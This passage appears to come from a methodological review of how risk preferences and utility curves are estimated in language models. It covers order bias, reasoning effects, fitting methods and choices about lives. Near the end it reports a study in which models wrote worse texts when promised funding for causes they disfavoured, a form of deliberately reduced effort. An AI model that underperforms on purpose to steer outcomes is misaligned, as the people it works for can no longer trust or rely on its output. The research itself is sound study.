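| Order bias | Preference of 1 becomes | Preference of 4 becomes | Ratio | Fitted a | Fitted k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 4.0 | 0.80 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 3.84 | 4.2 | 0.81 | 19 |
| 1.4 | 0.66 | 3.26 | 5.0 | 0.83 | 17 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 1.86 | 9.1 | 0.88 | 11 |

A bias of 0.6 barely changes the estimates, but a bias of 3 makes the model look considerably less risk averse than it is and about half as decisive.

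Averaging does not change which option is favored, provided the bias is the same in both orders. The switching point therefore stays the same, and menus on both sides of it keep the estimate of the exponent a accurate. If the researcher adds sure sums of about $22 and $37, where the log-odds are −4 and −1, least squares on the averaged data gives a = 0.80 again, and only k is wrong, at about 9. The estimate of a in the table is distorted because both menus lie on the same side of the switching point, so the fit has to extrapolate to it.

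A parameter that weighs two attributes against each other is harder to estimate without bias, and the error can go in either direction depending on the menus. Suppose a difference in return changes the log-odds by 4 and a difference in risk changes them by 1. If each difference appears in its own menu, averaging over orders reduces the estimated β to 44% of its true value. If the two differences always appear together, reinforcing each other in some menus and opposing each other in others, the estimate is 73% too high.

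The researcher can easily correct this bias because they know which order produced each answer. Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities recovers the true preferences of 1 and 4. With sampled answers, the researcher can keep separate counts for the two orders and include a constant for label A in the likelihood. If the bias varies from menu to menu, the constant won't remove all of it, but a remaining bias of 0.6 would change the exponent in this example by less than 0.01.

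### Averaging over reasoning texts

Reasoning can split a model's answers in the same way. Suppose half of the model's reasoning texts focus on the average payoff and shift the log-odds by 3 towards the gamble, while the other half focus on certainty and shift them by 3 towards the sure option. The share of sure choices over many runs then equals the average computed above, and preferences of 1 and 4 again become 0.20 and 1.86.

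A smoother spread distorts the fitted exponent much less. If the push is normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of 3, the preferences become 0.46 and 1.94, a ratio of 4.2. The fitted exponent is 0.81 and k falls to about 10. So a model can give a misleading exponent when its reasoning splits into two groups across runs, but smoother variation mostly lowers k, which makes the model look less decisive.

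Correcting for this is harder here because researchers can record the order of the options before the model answers, but not how much a reasoning text will shift the answer. A mixed logit, which adds a random term for each run and estimates its spread, can allow for this shift. However, the researcher has to assume a shape for the term's distribution, and the two cases above show how much the results depend on that shape. Averaging the log-odds at the token that settles the answer would also recover 1 and 4, if the provider reveals those log-odds.

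A researcher who only wants to know how often the model will gamble can use the averaged share without correction. But it is misleading to treat the exponent fitted to that share as a description of how the model values money.

### Which menus decide the fit when the curve is wrong

Least squares and maximum likelihood give the same exponent if the power curve is right. If it is wrong, the lopsided menus have the most influence on the least-squares fit, because they have the largest log-odds and often the largest misses. Maximum likelihood weights each menu roughly in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model picks a given option. This weight is 0.25 at indifference and only 0.02 when the model picks one option 98% of the time.

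Suppose a model follows a = 0.8 and k = 20 on three menus that each offer a sure amount or a 50% chance of $100. On a fourth menu, where the sure amount is $80, its log-odds of choosing the sure amount level off at 4.0 instead of reaching the 6.7 that those parameters predict.

| Sure amount | Model's log-odds for the sure option | Least squares (a = 0.89) | Likelihood (a = 0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
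| $10 | −6.8 | −5.8 | −5.0 |
| $40 | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| $45 | +0.6 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| $80 | +4.0 | +5.0 | +4.9 |

Least squares moves the switching point from $42 to $46 to reduce the errors at the two ends. The resulting curve predicts that the model will usually gamble rather than take $45, but the model takes the $45 in 64% of its answers. The likelihood fit correctly predicts the model's usual choice on both close menus. Its log-odds errors at $10 are larger, but they make little difference to the predicted probabilities.

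The fitting method causes this gap rather than the kind of data, since option probabilities entered into the likelihood also give 0.80. A study that fits logits by least squares and sampled answers by likelihood can therefore find two different exponents for the same model, even if the samples match the option probabilities exactly. Buchanan and Foster use this pairing for their open-weight and commercial models. The effect may be small in their data, since β changed little when they replaced the designed menus with random ones.

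If the utility function is wrong, the fitted curvature also depends on the sampling temperature. In the example, a likelihood fit to answers sampled at a temperature of 2 gives a = 0.83. At higher temperatures the estimate approaches the least-squares value of 0.89, because every choice moves closer to an even split and the fit weights all the menus about equally. Buchanan and Foster suggest repeating a sampled estimate at other fixed temperatures to check that β stays the same while k rescales. With one-token answers, a change in β larger than sampling noise is evidence against the utility function.

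### How wrong the curve can be

A power curve implies that a model gives up the same percentage of a gamble's average payoff to avoid risk, whether the stakes are $10 or $10 million. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* with 50-50 gambles that paid either half or one and a half times their average. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk neutral when the average was $10 and gave up about 8% when it was $10 million. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash went from about 5% to about 15%. Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of neutral throughout.

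GPT-5.6 Sol's exponent goes from 1 to about 0.4 across the stakes. The other two models start near 0.6 and end up more risk averse than any power curve with a positive exponent allows, since such a curve can't produce a discount above 13.4% on these gambles. A single exponent fitted to all the stakes would be an average, and which stakes influence it most would depend on the fitting method.

The choice of functional form can matter even more. Ge and colleagues fitted two versions of prospect theory to the same answers from 360 people. The version with one decisiveness parameter and one loss-aversion parameter gave an exponent of 0.04, which is extreme risk aversion. The version that instead had separate decisiveness parameters for gains and losses gave 0.87. The two fitted about equally well. Ge and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the first version, in which loss aversion and decisiveness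 can't be told apart when all the outcomes are losses, so the fitted exponent compensates. People look very different from language models under the first version, but their exponent is within the models' range under the second.

No single family of curves suits every model. Wang, Li and Chen compared utility functions and found that a constant-relative-risk-aversion curve, which belongs to the power family, fitted Qwen2.5 7B best, while a different type fitted Llama 3.1 8B best. A power exponent would therefore be a fair summary for Qwen but a distorted one for Llama.

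### What reasoning does to the estimate

Buchanan and Foster refitted four open-weight models after telling them to explain their reasoning before choosing. The table compares the results with the range of β across the three prompt wordings they tried without reasoning.

| Model | β, immediate answer | β, after reasoning | β over three wordings, immediate | k, immediate | k, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
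| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0050 | 0.0002 to 0.0091 | 0.039 | 0.182 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0065 | 0.0043 to 0.0114 | 0.098 | 0.237 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0097 | 0.0051 to 0.0079 | 0.249 | 0.260 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0039 | 0.0031 to 0.0036 | 0.311 | 0.608 |

Risk aversion was more than 40% lower in Llama and Ministral after reasoning than when they answered at once, and about a quarter higher in Gemma and Qwen. For Llama, the guaranteed return equivalent to a portfolio with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20% rose from 7.6% to 9.7%. For Gemma, the equivalent guaranteed return fell from 8.3% to 7.2%. Gemma also moved from third most risk averse of the four models to most risk averse.

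Some of this difference may come from wording, because asking for reasoning also changes the prompt. For Llama and Ministral, the reasoned estimate lies within the range produced by rewording alone, and one of the rewordings moved β further than reasoning did. For Gemma and Qwen, the estimate lies outside that range, so reasoning is a more likely cause, though three wordings are too few to show how far another could move β. Variation between reasoning texts may also explain part of the difference, but Buchanan and Foster don't report standard errors for the reasoned fits or how many texts they used per menu.

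Order bias changed more than risk aversion did when the models reasoned before answering. It rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama, from 0.38 to 1.52 in Ministral and from 0.72 to 2.13 in Gemma, and in Qwen it reversed sign, from 0.30 to −1.14. Averaging probabilities over the two orders would have barely affected the risk-aversion estimate for Llama's immediate answers but seriously distorted the one for its reasoned answers. A researcher who averaged this way could mistake an effect of reasoning on order bias for an effect on risk aversion.

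### Models trained to reason

Ge and colleagues compared conversational models with models trained to reason. On gambles with stated probabilities, the exponents were similar, at 0.81 to 0.87 for three leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 0.79 to 0.93 for four conversational models. By this measure, the two groups differed mostly in decisiveness (k), which for gains was 815 to 1,000 in the reasoning models and 27 to 221 in the conversational ones. The highest value the fit allowed was 1,000. The reasoning models' choices also correlated more strongly with those of a pure payoff maximiser, at 0.86 or more, compared with less than 0.5 for the conversational models.

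The fitted exponents are less reliable than the contrast in decisiveness, because the study used three basic pairs of gambles and a wide range of exponents can fit near-unanimous answers. Two reasoning versions of OLMo 3, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, both had a fitted exponent of 1.33 and decisiveness at the upper limit. A probability-weighting parameter of 1.16 offsets the risk seeking that this exponent would otherwise suggest, and the two models are probably just making the same few choices every time.

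The results also depend on how the gambles are presented. When Ge and colleagues replaced the stated probabilities with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs, the three reasoning models had exponents of 0.98 to 1.01, while those of the conversational models spread out to a range of 0.83 to 1.57. Asking for a one-sentence justification moved most models towards maximising the average payoff, and asking for a mathematical one often moved them part of the way back.

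### Wording, order and format in older and newer models

Mikaelson and colleagues measured how much such details shift the certainty equivalent. Their basic menu offered a 50% chance of 20 tokens (an invented currency) or one of eleven sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens. They varied the order, the answer format, whether the sure amounts appeared in one prompt or separate ones, and whether the model wrote an explanation before answering. They ran each version 50 times at temperature 1.

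The older OpenAI models had certainty equivalents closer to the average payoff of 10 when they gave an explanation or saw all the amounts together. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that these conditions make it easier to calculate the average and compare it with the sure amount. Among the full-size models, the average certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, and the differences between conditions shrank.

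The spacing of the menus affects the fitted exponent, as the last figure shows. In the certainty equivalent formula, 9.49 gives a = 0.93, which suggests slight risk aversion. But a model that gambles against a sure 9 and takes a sure 10 could have any exponent from 0.87 to 1. A risk-neutral model makes these same choices if it takes the sure amount when the options tie at 10, and the fit puts its switching point halfway between 9 and 10. Mikaelson and colleagues rightly treat 9.49 as risk neutral. Most of the frontier models they tested now switch this abruptly, so their exponents are often no more precise than the gap between neighbouring menus.

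The table gives the largest shift in certainty equivalent, in tokens, that each detail produced in four recent models. The models ran at their default reasoning settings.

| Model | Order | One prompt or separate | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.95 | 1.46 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Opus 5 is the least stable of the four models because these figures are sizes of shifts, although the accompanying text calls it the more stable model. A drop of 1.46 tokens from 9.5 would lower the exponent from 0.93 to 0.76. Rewriting the prompt without changing its content moved Opus 5 by up to 0.86 tokens, even after Mikaelson and colleagues excluded the most extreme fifth of the rewrites. It moved the other three models by less than 0.01 tokens.

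That stability held for a bare menu of tokens but not for a vignette about a pension fund, where GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5 all became strongly risk averse. In a sample answer, Opus 5 calculates that the riskier fund has the higher average return, then rejects it because of fiduciary duty. This may help to explain why reasoning did not push all of Buchanan and Foster's models towards risk neutrality. When the options are portfolios rather than tokens, reasoning may lead a model to the usual advice about prudent investing as well as to an average.

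Interventions meant to affect a choice can also change the fitted curvature. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) induced fear in models, either through the prompt or by altering their internal activity, and the fitted exponent fell below 1.

### Comparisons within one model

No published study seems to have fitted a utility curve to both the option probabilities and the sampled answers of one model on the same menus of gambles. Buchanan and Foster have both kinds of data, but from different models. The closest comparison outside risk is the diaper experiment, where the two measures gave practically the same price coefficient when there were many runs. *UtilityBench* (2026) compares token probabilities, agreement between repeated samples and stated confidence on the same local models, but uses them to rank answers by reliability. Token probabilities were useful for this ranking, and agreement between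 samples added little. Token probabilities ranked answers better when the prompt also asked for a confidence figure, so collecting two measures in one prompt can change one of them.

Fitted comparisons of choices with stated amounts are also missing. Zhu and colleagues come closest with their two preference maps of Gemma 2 9B, one smooth and one coarse. Their prompt for the stated amounts gives the model $100 and asks for the most it would pay to play, so the maps may differ partly because a buying price is not quite a certainty equivalent. Zhu and colleagues used each map to find a direction in the model's internal activity that tracks risk preference. The two directions had a correlation of 0.64 in the last layer examined, so the maps do have something in common, but the correlation was −0.63 in the first layer. Zhu and colleagues also judged that neither expected utility nor prospect theory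 reproduced the map from choices, so an exponent fitted to it might have meant little.

Economists have compared people's choices with their stated valuations for half a century, and have usually found that people look more risk averse when they choose. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, argue that much of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Suppose someone's true certainty equivalent for a gamble is $42. She might choose the gamble over a sure $40 in 60% of trials but value it above $40 in 80%, only because her stated amounts are less noisy than her choices. Under the paper's basic assumptions about noise, a stable preference requires only that both percentages fall on the same side of 50%.

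By that looser standard, 80–90% of the 747 reanalysed experiments were compatible with stable preferences. A sharper test, using data that linked each person's choices to the same person's valuations, rejected stability in about 80% of 84 groups. Choices looked more risk averse than valuations in about half of the groups and less risk averse in the other half, so there is no standard correction to apply to models. A single model is easier to study in one respect, because its data don't combine different people's preferences and the 50% rule applies directly to each menu.

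### The missing test

The test needs an open-weight model and one set of menus, with sure amounts on both sides of the switching point, several probabilities and both orders. Each kind of data comes from its own fresh prompt:

1. Read the label logits at the first token.
2. Sample one-token answers from the identical prompt at temperature 1.
3. Sample answers after reasoning, with the same number of texts for every menu.
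4. Ask for the certainty equivalent of each gamble, many times, without mentioning a price.

Fitting each measure separately then isolates the causes of the differences in curvature. The likelihood should give the same exponent, apart from sampling noise, whether it is fitted to option probabilities or to one-token answers, so a larger gap points to a mistake in reading tokens or parsing answers. Least squares and the likelihood, applied to the same logits, differ only in how they weight the menus, so the gap between them measures how wrong the curve is. The gap between immediate and reasoned answers gives the effect of reasoning, and a second immediate prompt worded like the reasoning prompt shows how much of that gap comes from the wording. The last step is to compare the stated amounts with the choices, both by exponent and menu by menu with the 50% rule.

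To judge whether the two exponents really differ, the researcher can resample whole menus at random, refit both measures to each sample and look at the spread of the difference between them. The effects of menus that shift both exponents the same way then mostly cancel out. For a model with a = 0.8 and k = 20 and evenly spread menus, about 800 one-token answers would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 from the exponent estimated from the logits. Comparing two sampled conditions needs about twice as many answers per condition.

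A researcher who can't rely on stated amounts could add certainty equivalents estimated from repeated offers that the model accepts or rejects. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) reports that spacing the offers logarithmically made the estimates less precise for large prizes, and that GPT-4o often misjudged the size of the offers when a gamble lost money on average. Using evenly spaced offers and gambles with only gains avoids both problems.

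## Choices about lives, where models refuse or always answer the same way

A choice between saving 40 lives for certain and a 50% chance of saving 100 is easy to analyse only if the model treats it like a choice about money. The model may instead refuse to choose between people, pick whichever option mentions the larger number, or always answer A because it has no preference. Refusals leave gaps in the frequencies of sampled answers, and forcing the model to answer with an option token hides them from the token probabilities. The other two habits produce unanimous answers and lopsided token probabilities that reveal little about how the model values lives.

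The habit of choosing the option with the larger number is the easiest to detect. A model with this habit would take a 1% chance of saving 100 people over saving 40 for certain, a choice that expected utility can explain only if the utility function has an exponent above 5. One or two such menus are worth including, because on ordinary menus the habit looks like risk seeking.

### Fitting utilities to numbers of lives

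In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to compare descriptions of 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. In further experiments, the outcomes were numbers of lives saved in different countries. Each prompt showed two outcomes, asked which state of the world the model would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders, usually sampled ten answers per prompt at temperature 1, and pooled the counts.

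They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome a utility that varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / sqrt(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This works much like the logit choice rule, except that the scale differs from menu to menu because each outcome has its own variance.

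For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the mean utilities of different numbers of lives:

U(N) = m ln N + b

They used these curves to calculate exchange rates, and reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

The logarithmic curves come from comparisons of sure outcomes, so they don't establish how a model values gambles over lives. If they did apply to gambles, they would imply strong risk aversion. An even chance of saving 10 or 100 people, which saves 55 on average, would be worth only about 32 saved for certain. But any model that prefers saving more people will choose 100 over 50, whatever its attitude to risk, so the bend in the curve depends on how noisy the choices are and on what the Thurstonian model assumes about that noise. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models valued gambles closer to the expected utility of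 their outcomes, but their examples involve money and elections. Testing for risk aversion over lives still requires menus with gambles over lives.

### Does a forced choice create the preference?

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that GPT-4o's ranking of countries came from the lack of a neutral answer. They asked for its preference on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint and on a four-point scale without one. GPT-4o valued lives from different countries equally on the five-point scale but placed them in a hierarchy on the four-point scale.

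Mazeika and colleagues partly answer this objection. They argue that a model with no preference between two options often chooses the same position in both orders, and that pooling the orders correctly records this as a 50–50 split. GPT-4o, for example, answered A in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car. In both orders, it chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Across many models, pooling the two orders also made the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices.

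However, ordinary order bias would produce the same results. Suppose a model has a bias of 6 in log-odds towards label A and a real preference of 1 for the first outcome. It answers A more than 99% of the time in both orders, so the pooled share for the first outcome is 50.3%. Without the bias, that share would be 73%. Ten samples in each order would usually all be A, so the researcher would record indifference.

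Token probabilities could distinguish between the two explanations. If GPT-4o is indifferent over a range of sums around $3,000, its log-odds should stay the same across that range. If it has a preference but the bias outweighs it, the log-odds should change with the sum even while the answer stays A.

The argument about fixed positions also doesn't explain the hierarchy of countries. If GPT-4o had shown neutrality between countries by always answering A, pooling would have given 50–50 splits and no hierarchy. A weak preference fits both findings better, because a model may choose "neutral" when that option is available but still favor one country when it isn't.

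A weak preference can also produce a large exchange rate. Suppose a model's utility rises by 0.3 for each unit of ln N, where N is the number of lives, and is 0.69 higher for lives in one country than in another. Suppose also that the utility of every outcome has a variance of 1. With equal numbers of lives, the model chooses the favoured country 69% of the time. Offsetting that preference takes ten times as many lives from the other country, because the model's utility rises so slowly with the number of lives. If its utility rose by 1 per unit of ln N, twice as many would be enough. A study that reports exchange rates should therefore also report the choice shares at equal numbers of lives.

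*Mind the Gap*, a 2026 paper on elicitation protocols, suggests that forced choices mix strong preferences with very weak ones. It ranked 16 values for each model, once from direct comparisons and once from forced choices in moral dilemmas. Allowing neutral answers in the direct comparisons and leaving them out of the ranking raised the correlation between the two rankings from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because few decisive choices remained.

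### Rankings that appear only in the average

The test of moral rankings by Wasson and colleagues compared kinds of wrongdoing rather than numbers of lives. In one menu, the model has to say which is morally worse, a boy who lays traps to kill stray cats or a man who stops his wife from leaving home. Six levels of severity, two orders and five models gave 60 sets of first-token probabilities, each covering the 21 pairs that can be formed from seven moral principles.

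A set fits a single ranking if the model's majority choices never form a cycle. Of the 60 sets, 36 met this condition. Only 8 passed a stricter test, which required the model to choose the higher-ranked option in every pair with a probability of at least 90%, and 6 of those were from GPT-5.2. Just 13 sets fitted a mixture of several rankings.

Of the 60 sets, 36 fit a single ranking, far more than the 0.24% expected if a coin toss decided each pair. But reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented one, in 26 of 30 cases. A change in one of the 21 pairs was enough to count, so this result could arise if each pair independently had about a 9% chance of changing. Some changes were much larger, however, as in one of Grok's sets, where physical harm went from the worst of the seven violations to the second least bad.

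Wasson and colleagues either tested the two orders separately or averaged all 12 of a model's sets. They did not test each severity level after correcting its pairs for order bias, so some of the failures may come from bias that a researcher could remove.

Averaging all 12 sets made the models look much more consistent. Four of the five each fitted a single ranking, and these rankings were nearly identical, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets. Wasson and colleagues call this an aggregation artefact. The average may still describe a real tendency, since people also rated the physical harms as more severe than the disloyal acts at every level. But it poorly predicts what a model will choose from a particular menu.

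Averaging two sets of probabilities that each fit a ranking can also produce a set that fits none. Suppose that in one set, a model judges x worse than y with probability 0.9, y worse than z with probability 0.6, and x worse than z with probability 0.9. In another set, these probabilities are 0.2, 0.9 and 0. From worst to best, the first set fits the ranking x, y, z, and the second fits y, z, x. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which form a cycle where x is worse than y, y is worse than z, and z is worse than x.

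A utility curve fitted to pooled data has the same weakness. Suppose a very decisive model (k = 100) has a utility exponent a of 1 when the prompt describes a public-health budget and 0.5 when it describes a rescue at sea. The gamble is a 50% chance of saving 100 people, and the sure amounts are 20, 30, 40 and 60. In the data pooled across both wordings, the model takes the sure option about 0%, 50%, 50% and 100% of the time. Maximum likelihood then gives a = 0.67 and k = 16, which describes a moderately risk-averse and much less decisive model than the one observed under either wording. The fitted curve also predicts that the model takes the sure option 30% of the time at 30 and 66% at 40, when the pooled rate is about 50% at both.

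Researchers should therefore fit each wording separately, after correcting for order, before pooling them. If the exponents agree within their errors, pooling makes the estimate more precise; otherwise, the spread between wordings is more useful than the pooled exponent.

### Refusals that rise with the stakes

Discarding refusals can change the shape of the estimated utility curve when refusals depend on both the number of lives and the choice the model would have made. For example, a model with a = 0.8 and k = 20 might choose between a 50% chance of saving everyone at stake and saving 40% of them for certain. Utility is rescaled so that the largest prize in each menu is worth 1. If the model never refused, it would gamble 60% of the time, however many lives were at stake.

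Suppose the model sometimes refuses when it would otherwise have gambled, perhaps because gambling with lives seems reckless. It refuses none of these gambles when 100 lives are at stake, a quarter of them when 1,000 are, and three quarters when 10,000 are. The table shows 100 answers at each level, and the exponents are calculated on the assumption that the researcher knows k.

| Lives at stake | Gamble / sure / refusal | Gamble's share without refusals | Fitted a | Forced option probability |
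|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 / 40 / 0 | 60% | 0.80 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 45 / 40 / 15 | 53% | 0.77 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 15 / 40 / 45 | 27% | 0.65 | 60% |

The model seems to become more risk averse as the stakes rise, although its underlying choices don't change. If refusals had replaced sure options instead of gambles, it would have seemed to become less risk averse. Of the remaining 240 answers, pooled across stakes, 120 are gambles, which gives an exponent of 0.76.

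The forced token gives the right exponent here only because the example assumes that forcing doesn't change the underlying choice. It also doesn't show that the model declines almost half of the questions about 10,000 lives. The probability outside the labels may not reveal such refusals either. In the moral trade-offs of Wasson and colleagues, Gemini sometimes assigned probability to tokens such as "Both" or "Neither", but never more than 0.074%.

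*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) cites an experiment by Slama and colleagues in which models' refusals followed their measured preferences. If refusals depend on preferences, discarding them filters the data partly by the preferences being estimated.

A better approach is to treat refusal as a third outcome, report all three counts for every menu, and count neutral answers such as "it depends" separately from refusals. The researcher can then fit two curves, one for how the chance of refusal changes with the number of lives and one for the remaining choices. The second curve needs bounds, like the earlier ones for free replies. In the bottom row of the table, the underlying share of gambles lies between 15% and 60%, and the exponent between 0.58 and 0.80.

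Comparing answers across different wordings may narrow these bounds. If a prompt that stresses that the question is hypothetical halves the refusals but leaves the shares among the other answers unchanged, selection is less likely to be biasing the estimate. The test isn't conclusive, because the new wording may also change the model's choices.

### Whether choices respond to the number of lives

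An exponent fitted to a model's choices means little if those choices don't depend on the number of lives at stake. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) varied the ratio of lives saved to lives sacrificed from 1:10 to 10:1 across nine moral dilemmas. When the dilemmas were presented as text, most of the six models became more likely to act as the ratio improved. Llama 3.2 90B's probability of acting rose from 0.1 to 0.6. With the same dilemmas as images, its probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 at every ratio, so those answers could not reveal a curve over lives.

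Even the text results depend on more than the number of lives. If only the lives counted, swapping the numbers would reverse the log-odds, and a probability of 0.1 at 1:10 would become 0.9 at 10:1. Llama's 0.6 implies a constant of about −0.9 in log-odds against acting, with the numbers adding 1.3 at 10:1 and subtracting 1.3 at 1:10. The constant could be a reluctance to sacrifice anyone. If the fit left it out, the utility curve would have to account for that reluctance. Yang and colleagues also ran the models at temperature 0, so the probabilities probably reflect differences between dilemmas more than randomness in the answer to any one of them. A scale fitted to these probabilities would therefore not be comparable with one from repeated sampling.

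Economists who estimate the value of public goods commonly check for this problem with a scope test, which measures whether people would pay more for a larger benefit. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) applied it to six models that advised a household how to vote on a tax for cleaner water. They also checked whether support fell as the tax rose. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round answers, even at $3,000 a year, so its votes put no upper limit on the policy's value. Claude Sonnet 5 never voted yes at $3,000, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so 8% of the time. These two models, the newest of the six, also passed every scope test that the researchers could score.

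Stated amounts didn't show the same insensitivity. When Alexander and Kling asked Haiku for the highest acceptable tax, its median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, even though the household in that prompt had a higher income. The flat voting curve may partly reflect a tendency to answer yes or to pick the second option, because the prompt always listed "No" first.

A study of choices about lives can run the corresponding check by raising the number of lives saved for certain until it equals the gamble's prize, and separately raising the prize while holding the certain number fixed. If a model's choices never change across these menus, its exponent cannot be estimated, however precise its token probabilities are. Passing the check shows only that the answers are coherent, since a model could pass by applying a memorised rule.

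### Do fitted utilities predict effort?

If a utility curve describes a model's preferences, the model might put more effort into achieving outcomes that rank higher on it. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with seven models. For each model, they fitted utilities to four sets of outcomes. Three sets were numbers of lives saved, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species, and the fourth was policies. The utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%, and with at least 88.9% accuracy in each of the 28 fits.

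The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated texts from Chinese. Each prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models judged each pair of texts without seeing the promised outcomes.

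| Comparison | How often the first version won | Clear effects in the expected direction, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility against low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Urged to make an effort against not urged | 76.8% | 25 |
| Told it is "world-class" against "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 |

The 95% interval for the first row is 48.7% to 53.6%, which is consistent with a small average effect but not with one as large as that of a direct instruction. The other two rows show that the models could write better and that the judges could recognize the improvement.

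Promises to fund harmful causes affected the models' work. Texts written under such a promise won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts written without one. This counts against one possible explanation, that the models didn't take the promised funding seriously. Zhou and Ackerman removed refusals before this comparison, which probably makes the effect look smaller than it was, since refusing is the strongest way to withhold effort.

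The experiment tests utilities as incentives, not how a model would allocate scarce medical care, where the choice itself decides who benefits. Some evidence suggests that preferences carry over to choices closer to that case. In the experiment by Slama and colleagues, models' advice on donations followed their measured preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility outcome more than 60% of the time when answering open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. A curve fitted to choices about lives may therefore help predict a model's recommendations, but each kind of recommendation needs its own test that counts refusals.
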